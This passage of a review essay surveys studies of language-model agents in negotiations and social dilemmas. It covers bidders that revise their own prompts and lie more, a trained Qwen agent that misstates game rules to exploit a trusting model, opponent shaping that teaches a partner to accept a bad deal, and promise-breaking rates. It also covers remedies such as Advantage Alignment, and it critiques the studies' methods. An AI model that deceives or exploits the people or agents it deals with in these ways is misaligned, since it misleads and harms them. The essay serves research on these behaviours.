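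The team also tested prompts that made a model track the other side's interests and plan each round. With these prompts, Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 26.8% to 19.1%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so the score alone can't explain how often these models lie.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can adapt to a score by revising its own prompt, without any change to its weights. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) tested this in 50 scenarios where two agents compete for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile with its true skills, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o compares each statement with the bidder's profile and counts the false claims.

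The team designed the profiles to make lying tempting. In one scenario, a client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The game ends when the client picks a winner, so the winner never has to deliver the website and faces no penalty for a false promise.

Ying and colleagues measured how often a bidder won and used three measures of deception:

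- the share of sessions with at least one falsehood
- the average number of false claims in a session
- the share of a bidder's messages that contained a falsehood, which they call deception density

Bidders lied in most sessions even when their instructions only told them to highlight their strengths. When each bidder made a single pitch, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained a falsehood, depending on the model. Explicit permission to misrepresent the profile raised the average density of falsehoods across the six models from 48% to 67%, but the average win rate rose only slightly, from 5.7% to 6.7%.

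Ying and colleagues conclude from this that lying more doesn't make a bidder more persuasive. But the single-pitch figures have two problems. If each bidder sends one message per session, the density should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, yet for GPT-5 with permission the density is 78% and the share is 98%. The win rates are also so low that most sessions must have ended without a winner, although the client is instructed to name one.

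In the longer debates, both bidders had the same permission and one of them always won, so their average win rate had to be 50% however much they lied. Kimi-K2's win rate against Qwen3-Max fell from 80% without permission to 66% with it, and Qwen3-Max's rose by the same amount. A test of whether permission helps a bidder win would have to give it to only one side.

In the experiment that gives the study its title, a bidder played a five-round session, reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions. Each bidder did this only once. The model's weights stayed fixed, whereas Piche and colleagues trained language models on a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. The table shows the results when the instructions neither permitted nor forbade lying.

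| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Density before | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

With the revised instructions, every model won more often and lied in more of its messages, but the extra lies don't necessarily explain the extra wins. Permission to lie had raised the share of messages containing lies by 18 percentage points on average and barely affected wins, whereas the revision raised that share by 15 points and the win rate by 31. The revision must therefore have changed something besides the amount of lying. The bidders may have chosen their lies better, or simply addressed the client's requirements more directly.

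Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision, in a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios. They advised some bidders to deceive and warned others that lies would ruin their reputation. Kimi-K2 won 90% of the time after the advice to deceive, and Gemini won every time after the warning. But the winners who had been warned still lied, so the experiment doesn't compare deception with honesty. Falsehoods appeared in only about 40% of their messages, but Gemini and Kimi-K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without advice.

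Strategies based on the advice to deceive transferred better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its contracts after that advice, compared with 67% after the advice to be honest. This is the study's best evidence that a bidder can learn deception as a general method, at least where nobody checks its claims. Ying and colleagues go further and call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that rivals with other strategies can't displace, but one revision by one bidder can't establish that.

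### How the winner of a tournament depends on the score

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at MIT modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. The 253 entrants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between the agents came from prompting. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a rental contract, a job and the price of a chair. The organisers scored value claimed, value created, the counterpart's satisfaction and the number of turns needed.

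The agent that claimed the most value used a technical trick to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It would have won a contest scored only on value claimed, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction, which also counted toward the overall ranking. The overall winner, which MIT Sloan names as NegoMate, planned in detail before it negotiated. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for satisfaction. A law student's prompt won the separate prize for value created, according to the University of Georgia School of Law.

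The results also depended on whether failed talks were counted. In the rental and job negotiations, agents with warm, empathetic prompts reached more deals and earned more points overall. Among talks that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents, and agents with dominant prompts earned more. Averaging only over completed deals will therefore favour dominance, while including failed talks will favour warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues compare this advantage of warmth with the success of "nice" programs in Axelrod's tournaments.

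*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier contest between agents and people in which some agents gained more points than their opponents while others were more likeable.

However, a counterpart's satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent was honest. One successful MIT entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Among the 13 models tested without the planning prompts in *PieArena*, GPT-5.2 had the best reputation but lied more often than most. Grok-3-mini lied least often and had the worst reputation.

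## Does training on individual reward end in defection?

Most of the language models in these negotiation studies were given their objective in a prompt rather than through a training reward. Naive multi-agent reinforcement learning trains each agent on its own reward as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment. In a social dilemma, two agents trained this way usually learn to defect against each other. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites showed this in 1996 for simple learning programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) recount in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that Jakob Foerster's team found the same in 2018 with policy-gradient methods, the family now used to train language models.

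Because defection dominates in each round, training pushes both agents toward it. An agent would get more reward by cooperating if the other agent retaliated against defection, but an untrained agent does not do this reliably, so its partner has little chance to learn to cooperate.

However, the outcome can depend on where learners start. Duque and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which simple learners reached a cooperative strategy after starting with high estimates of future rewards.

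### Scarcity, skill and patience

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can defect by choosing a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which agents must learn how to cooperate or defect. In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples.

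The team varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful, since one agent could not collect them all. An apple was always worth 1 point, so the same reward produced peaceful or aggressive agents depending on the supply.

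In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it. A bigger bonus for joint captures made the wolves hunt together more often.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. On this account, greater ability can help an agent cooperate or attack, depending on which is more difficult.

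Agents also defected more in both of these games when they gave more weight to future rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation requires players to care enough about later rounds. In Gathering, this difference is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, in apples collected without competition.

### Language models trained on their own points

Unlike the small networks in these experiments, a language model starts training with habits learned from human text. Piche and colleagues tested whether cooperative habits survive when each model is trained to maximize its own points. They used three two-player games of ten rounds each.

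The simplest game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs. The prompt labeled the moves A and B and did not name the game, so that the models could not simply repeat what they had read about it.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want, and if their combined claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims. The pair earns the most if each item goes to whoever values it more, but in any single round an agent gains by claiming everything.

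Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. The agents divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then each claims coins. If they report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the winner, they earn 100 points a round between them, or 50 each on average. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 each on average. The game reveals the hands and claims after each round, so an agent can punish a lie or a greedy claim in the next round.

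The team trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. All the models ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. The prisoner's dilemma provides the clearest evidence that training removed cooperative habits, because every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly improved before their scores collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models scored poorly from the start, so training had little cooperation to remove.

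These agents became greedy without becoming dishonest. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their true hands and then claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner was going to claim everything anyway.

### Learning to lie to a trusting partner

The agents did learn to lie when their partner believed them. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximize its own points in Trust-and-Split, this time against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit its partner, and the gap between their scores then widened.

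The Qwen agent got more coins partly by misstating the rules. When it had scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and should have most of them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the team's example, it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. Nobody had told the Qwen agent to deceive, but false claims helped it get more coins, so training made them more likely.

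A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps. Each of these runs took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, so training an agent to exploit a particular model can take little compute. But both larger models were set to low reasoning effort, and the same strategy might fail against a model with a higher setting. The team also doesn't report how often the agent lied, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from deception.

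### Changing the reward

One remedy is to train each agent on the sum of both agents' points. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly, averaging 49.9 points each out of a possible 50. Against an agent trained on its own points, however, a summed-reward agent got only 17.5, less than it would have earned by claiming every coin, while its opponent got 50.6. Duque and colleagues found the same weakness in small networks, which kept cooperating after their partner defected.

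More training might not fix this, because the summed score gives an agent little reason to defend itself. Suppose its partner has been claiming every coin, even with the losing hand. The agent could retaliate the next time it has the losing hand by claiming all ten coins instead of none, but that would cut the round's total from 100 points to 55. Retaliation raises the sum only if it teaches the partner to share later, which is impossible if the partner has finished training.

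A summed reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, because the agent is rewarded for what the others did too. According to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), this problem gets worse in larger groups. And the sum includes only the group's rewards, so sellers trained on it might raise their joint profit at their customers' expense.

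Hughes and colleagues instead kept individual rewards but subtracted a penalty for inequality. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s own reward and there are *N* agents, it trains on

*r<sub>i</sub>* − *e*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*, 0) − *g*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents *j*. The weight *e* sets the penalty for being behind, which the team compares to envy, and *g* sets the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5*g*, so an agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if *g* is above 0.4. Against a defector, it still prefers to defect. In this simple game, guilt therefore supports cooperation without making an agent accept exploitation, though mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

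The team tested both penalties on groups of five agents in two more complex games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean up waste. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and they never grow back in an area that has been picked clean. Agents can also fine each other; the sender loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned, but only if most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. The group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

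*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) lets the designer choose a target for how reward is divided between each agent and the others, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° means the others get all the reward. Each agent trains on its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target. The table shows the average total reward for groups of five, drawn from populations of 30, in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest.

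| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Wanting equal shares barely helped. Only populations with a much stronger concern for others did well, and in the all-altruist populations a few agents received most of the reward. The comparison also somewhat favours altruism, because the team chose the penalty size that worked best for altruistic agents in tests.

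Agents can also earn a bonus for influencing one another. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) give an agent a larger bonus the more another agent's likely next moves differ from what they would have been, on average, if the first agent had acted differently. This raised the total reward in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup game, an agent learned to move only to go after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see.

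A threat or a lie can also influence others. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative, but they argue that messages can influence a listener only if they are useful to it, because it would otherwise learn to ignore them. This argument holds only if the listener keeps learning. GPT-OSS-120B did not learn during its games with the Qwen agent, and it kept accepting false claims.

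### Binding contracts

Designers can also leave the agents selfish and change the rules of the game. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do and takes effect only if everybody accepts. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a contract makes each defector pay the other player 2.5 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperation now dominates, and selfish players have reason to sign because they would get 3 each instead of 1.

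Unlike the agents in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, these agents cannot break a contract. They can still defect, but the environment then automatically transfers points from the defector to the victim, who ends up with 2.5 points instead of 0.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents can observe the whole game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. But the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the example above, A could add a signing fee of almost 2 points. B would still accept, because cooperating would leave B with slightly more than 1 point after the fee, while A would get almost 5. The contract removes the incentive to defect but allows a result nearly as unequal as a successful betrayal. The guarantee no longer holds if more than one agent can propose contracts.

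In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup and Harvest, the team's training method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller choosing every agent's moves. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma to solve. But the team had to design a type of contract for each game, such as a payment for each piece of waste removed. This would be much harder where nobody knows in advance which actions to reward.

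### Changing how agents learn

Opponent shaping is training that accounts for how an agent's actions change what the other agents learn. Foerster's team introduced it in 2018 with a method called LOLA, in which an agent simulates its opponent's next learning step and improves its own expected return after that step. LOLA agents learned tit for tat, but the computation the method requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

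Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues, is cheaper because it only changes the number by which training strengthens or weakens each move. In ordinary training, this number is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better its return was than expected. Let *A<sub>t</sub>* be agent A's advantage in round *t*, *B<sub>t</sub>* agent B's advantage in the same round, and *d* the discount factor. Advantage Alignment replaces *A<sub>t</sub>* with

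*A<sub>t</sub>* + *β* *d* *B<sub>t</sub>* (*d* *A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *d*<sup>2</sup> *A*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + …).

The first term is the ordinary update. The bracket adds up how well A has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more, and *B<sub>t</sub>* measures how well B is doing now. Their product strengthens moves that help B if A has done well so far, and weakens them if A has done badly. The constant *β* sets how much this product counts compared with A's own gain.

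In this example, *β* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. A's advantage in round 1 is 2 because B treated it well. There is no earlier round, so training uses that 2 unchanged. If A cooperates in round 2, its own advantage is −1 and B's is 3. The extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43, so training uses −1 + 2.43 = 1.43. A becomes more likely to cooperate in that situation, even though its own advantage from cooperating was negative. If round 1 had gone badly for A, with an advantage of −2, the result would be −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, and A would become less likely to cooperate. The table adds the case where A defects in round 2, with an advantage of 1 for A and −3 for B.

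| A's move in round 2 | Ordinary training | After a good round 1 | After a bad round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1 | 1.43 | −3.43 |
| Defects | 1 | −1.43 | 3.43 |

Ordinary training strengthens defection in both situations. With the extra term, A learns to repay good treatment and punish bad treatment, much as tit for tat does. B then earns more by treating A well, so it has a reason to cooperate if it is also learning.

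Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained this way learned something close to tit for tat. They also tested the method in a seven-player version of Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, and no other method averaged above 0.94.

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models trained in three ways.

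| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed points | Summed points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated less fully with each other than summed-reward agents did, but they could defend themselves. Against a greedy opponent they got 26.2 points, slightly less than the 27.5 they would have got by being greedy from the start. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated (last row). The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm, where they averaged 109.8 points with each other. With a program that always cooperated, they averaged 134 and the program earned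 102.7. Against a program that claimed everything, they earned 82.0 and the program earned 86.5.

When the team removed the extra term and kept the rest of the training the same, average scores in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. Telling an untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

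The team also trained a new agent to maximize its own points against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The same kind of naive training had produced an agent that exploited GPT-OSS-120B, but this one learned to cooperate. As in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, whether training on individual reward ends in defection therefore depends on whether the partner punishes cheating.

The method is not yet reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which lowered the average score to 41.6. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. If *β* is too large, agents can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium they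 have reached. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so a pair that reaches it may stay there.

Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which a competitor may not want to share, though the finished agent doesn't need them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two agents by adding up the advantages of all the others. But it still uses a single total for how well the agent has done. If one partner has cheated the agent badly, the extra term can therefore also make it less likely to help an honest partner.

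### Shaping an opponent in order to exploit it

An agent that can influence what others learn may also teach them to accept a bad deal. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma models on repeated games. One model in each pair was a naive learner, updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", saw a running count of past outcomes and was updated only after five such blocks, based on its total points across all of them. Training could therefore reward the shaper for moves that raised its score only after the opponent had changed its behaviour.

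In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners ended up with 1 point each per round. When one player was a shaper, it scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, so the opponent cooperated almost all the time while the shaper defected. The shaper cooperated at first but defected more and more as training went on. Giving a naive learner a similar summary of past moves did not produce this result, which suggests that the shaper's longer training horizon was responsible.

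The victim could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but its training missed this obvious improvement. A stronger learner might have found it. The experiment used only one small model, with 2 billion parameters, and the agents could not talk to each other.

The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In a stag hunt, where hunting stag together gives each player 4 points, naive pairs averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper and its opponent each got 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was worth 6 points to the shaper instead of 3. The shaper then led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return, and it scored 5.88 points to the opponent's 2.86. When they considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the equilibrium had the shaper cooperating while its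 opponent defected.

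## Do language models change when only the stated goal changes?

Piche and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by adjusting the weights. Most people who deploy an agent use a finished model and choose only the prompt's goal, the payoffs and the rules. If such an agent breaks a promise, the cause may be the payoffs, the wording or a tendency the model already had. An experiment can separate these causes only by changing one and holding the others fixed.

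### One goal in six games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues kept the stated goal constant. In every prompt, they told the model to maximise its final payout, then showed it its assigned promise and those of the other players. The six games included the Volunteer's Dilemma, the Diner's Dilemma and the fishing game on a lake that can collapse. In El Farol Bar, a player benefits from going out only if fewer than half of the players go. In Public Goods, players put up to five tokens each into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. In Weakest Link, each player picks an effort from 0 to 5, loses 2 points for each unit of that effort and receives 3 points for each unit of the lowest effort in the group.

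The table shows how often four of the nine models broke their promises in groups of three.

| Model | Volunteer's | Diner's | El Farol | Fishing | Public Goods | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 33% | 100% | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 67% | 83% | 55% | 83% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17% | 33% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 3% |
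| *An agent that ignores its promise* | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The last row follows from the design, in which each possible promise came up equally often. An agent that ignored its promise would still keep it by chance half the time in the two-move games and a sixth of the time in the six-move games, so it would break 66.7% of its promises over all six games. The nine models averaged 56.6%, and GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%. The average therefore looks more like indifference to promises someone else had made for the models than a preference for breaking them.

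The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found no mention of the promise in about half of the cases. That share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. But the prompts asked only for brief reasoning, and some companies filter what their models reveal, so a model may have weighed the promise even if its visible reasoning didn't mention it.

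Models broke promises 72.9% of the time when doing so could raise their own payoff without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. The lower rate could reflect restraint, but it could also reflect differences between the games, because the two situations mostly arise in different ones. In Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, every profitable breach harms the group, while in El Farol Bar and the Volunteer's Dilemma, none does.

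The Public Goods column gives the clearest evidence that the model matters. With the same goal, payoffs and wording, the four models broke between 0% and 83% of their promises. A low rate isn't always a sign of honesty. In 81% of the Weakest Link scenarios, Qwen3-30B kept a promise when breaking it would have raised its own payoff without hurting the group, so it may have missed the better move. Poor arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-30B also kept every promise in Public Goods, where the selfish move is easy to find. Half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's breaches in El Farol Bar lowered its own payoff, so a high rate isn't always a sign of cunning.

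The rows are harder to interpret than the columns. Qwen3-235B went from 0% in one game to 83% in another, but the games differ in their stories as well as their payoffs. A model's training data may include thousands of discussions of overfishing and very few of the Weakest Link game.

### Promises the models made themselves

*When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, found equally large differences between games when agents wrote their own announcements, although models may be more likely to keep a promise they have chosen. GPT-5.2, which broke nearly all its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, broke only 15.3% in Weakest Link. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in El Farol Bar. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma and none in Weakest Link, over 1,000 decisions.

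The low rates in Weakest Link fit the theory of cheap talk. If everyone announces an effort of 5 and delivers it, each player earns 5 points, and a player who drops to 4 earns only 4. A player whose announcement is believed therefore does best to carry it out, as with a promise to hunt stag. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player who promises to order the cheap dish has no such incentive to keep the promise.

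The models also changed their conduct during a match, because they could read what had happened in earlier rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In Public Goods, Claude and GPT-5.2 both started by breaking at least 97% of their announcements, and their rates fell to 10% or less. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than a third as it found that others would volunteer.

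The rate can fall because agents start keeping generous promises or because they stop making them. In Public Goods, Claude's rating of how much it could trust its partners rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5, which suggests that it saw them keep their promises.

The agents had planned most of their breaches in this experiment, whereas half of the breaches in the one-round games came with no mention of the promise. The procedure probably explains part of this difference. The private plan had to include both the action and the announcement, so a model could hardly overlook the announcement, and asking for both suggests that they might differ.

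Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. How much a model loses by believing announcements therefore depends on which models it plays with.

### Three goals for one model

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) changed the goal but kept the model and the payoffs fixed. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing its moves, which makes some promises checkable. For example, a program might cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against any other program. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and a player who switches to a greedier one gets mutual defection instead. Neither player can gain by switching,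 so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The model was Kimi-K2, which can read such programs fairly well. Given the code of 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted with up to 87% accuracy whether each would always cooperate with a cooperator. In the main experiment, it wrote Python programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, gain a point for a coin of their own colour and lose two points whenever the opponent takes one. After every ten rounds of play, each agent read its opponent's last program and wrote a new one, ten times in all.

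Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents three different goals:

- maximise your score
- maximise your score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- maximise your score, using deception where it helps

GPT-4o then judged what each program was trying to do. Agents with the deceptive goal attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead. Agents with the cooperative goal mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponents. Those told only to maximise their score mixed exploitation with defence.

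Changing only the wording of the goal clearly changed what the model wrote. Part of this result is obedience, since an agent told to deceive did so. The first goal is more informative because it doesn't specify how to behave. It produced opportunism but few feints, perhaps because a feint is less likely to work when the opponent can read the code. The count of feints is approximate because GPT-4o saw each agent's private description of its strategy, so a stated intention to mislead may have counted as a feint even if the code misled no opponent.

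These agents gained little from deception and did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types did best against cooperative agents, who lost some points to the other two types, but not many.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which a type's share grows when it earns more than average, to see which type would spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start. The simulation reuses average payoffs from ten runs of each pairing, all from a single model.

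### Permission to lie and memory of past lies

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) also used a single model, and varied what it could say and the information it had about the others. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each ran a small economy for up to 40 turns. An agent could build industry or an army, and it could attack one neighbour per turn to seize its industry. Polluting industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and if the biosphere ran out, every agent lost. The prompt also gave the false impression that green industry could restore the biosphere.

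In some runs, agents could declare whom they meant to attack next. This cut total collapse from 40% of runs to 7%, but the average number of attacks rose from 303 to 334 a run, and the share of agents still alive at the end fell from 65% to 35%.

Bhandary and colleagues compared each declaration with what the agent did on its next turn and counted three kinds of lie. A bluff is a threat that the agent doesn't carry out, a diversion is a threat against one target followed by an attack on another, and a backstab is an attack after a promise of peace. The share of false declarations rose from 44% when the prompt didn't mention lying to 65% when it said that lying was allowed. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34%. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

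The 44% figure probably overstates deception. It counted agents as lying even when they sensibly changed their plans because the situation had changed since their declaration, for instance because somebody else had already destroyed the target. The counts of Cicero's broken commitments had the same problem. The increase of 21 percentage points is better evidence, because agents in both conditions had reasons to change their plans. The payoffs and the model stayed the same, so the permission must have caused the increase. Permission had also increased falsehoods among Ying and colleagues' bidders. A sentence that allows lying may work partly as a hint that lying is expected.

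Backstabs are rare, but that is only partly reassuring. If an agent names one neighbour as its target and then attacks another, the victim may have felt just as safe as if the attacker had promised it peace.

In other runs, each agent saw a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been. The summaries barely changed the overall rate of lying, but they further reduced backstabs, and collapses fell from 13% of runs to none. In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, agents kept promises because victims punished those who broke them. Bhandary and colleagues' agents only received the information, and nothing required them to act on it.

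When the prompt allowed lies, the agents lied more, and the share that survived rose from 26% to 40% without the memory and from 32% to 47% with it. The agents also attacked each other slightly more often. False threats may have deterred some attacks or drawn armies away from others, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Managers, pay and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) kept the goal of maximising one's own earnings and changed the institutions around it. Five agents played Public Goods, with 20 tokens each per round and contributions multiplied by 1.6. Each token contributed returned only 0.32 to the contributor, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In some versions, a manager could spend its own tokens to punish or reward the others, removing or adding three tokens for each one spent.

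With no manager and no communication, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed in every round, groups of Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases, and groups of Qwen Plus never contributed. With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement leads models that would otherwise defect to contribute.

Their own results suggest that communication was the cause instead. The groups with managers could also talk, while the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment, letting groups talk without a manager raised Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. The threat of punishment seems to have added little, and 13% to 33% of Qwen's promises in the managed groups were still false.

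Public messages raised cooperation in every group that was not already contributing all the time. Private messages alone helped much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with them (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%).

Paying the manager tests the effect of payoffs, because the salary gives whoever holds the job five extra tokens a round without changing the goal. The salary increased private offers to trade votes for favours. Per 100 decisions, Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 and Claude's from 20 to 24. Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok made none without the salary and between 1.4 and 7.2 with it. GPT-4o made none either way. Such a deal isn't necessarily dishonest, and it may help the group if the manager rewards those who contribute. But the agents carried out only 18% of the deals that the team could trace to the end. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

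Elections did little to discipline a manager. In groups made up of one model, the incumbent won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, challengers won 4 of 48. Votes usually split among several challengers, so the incumbent could win without a majority.

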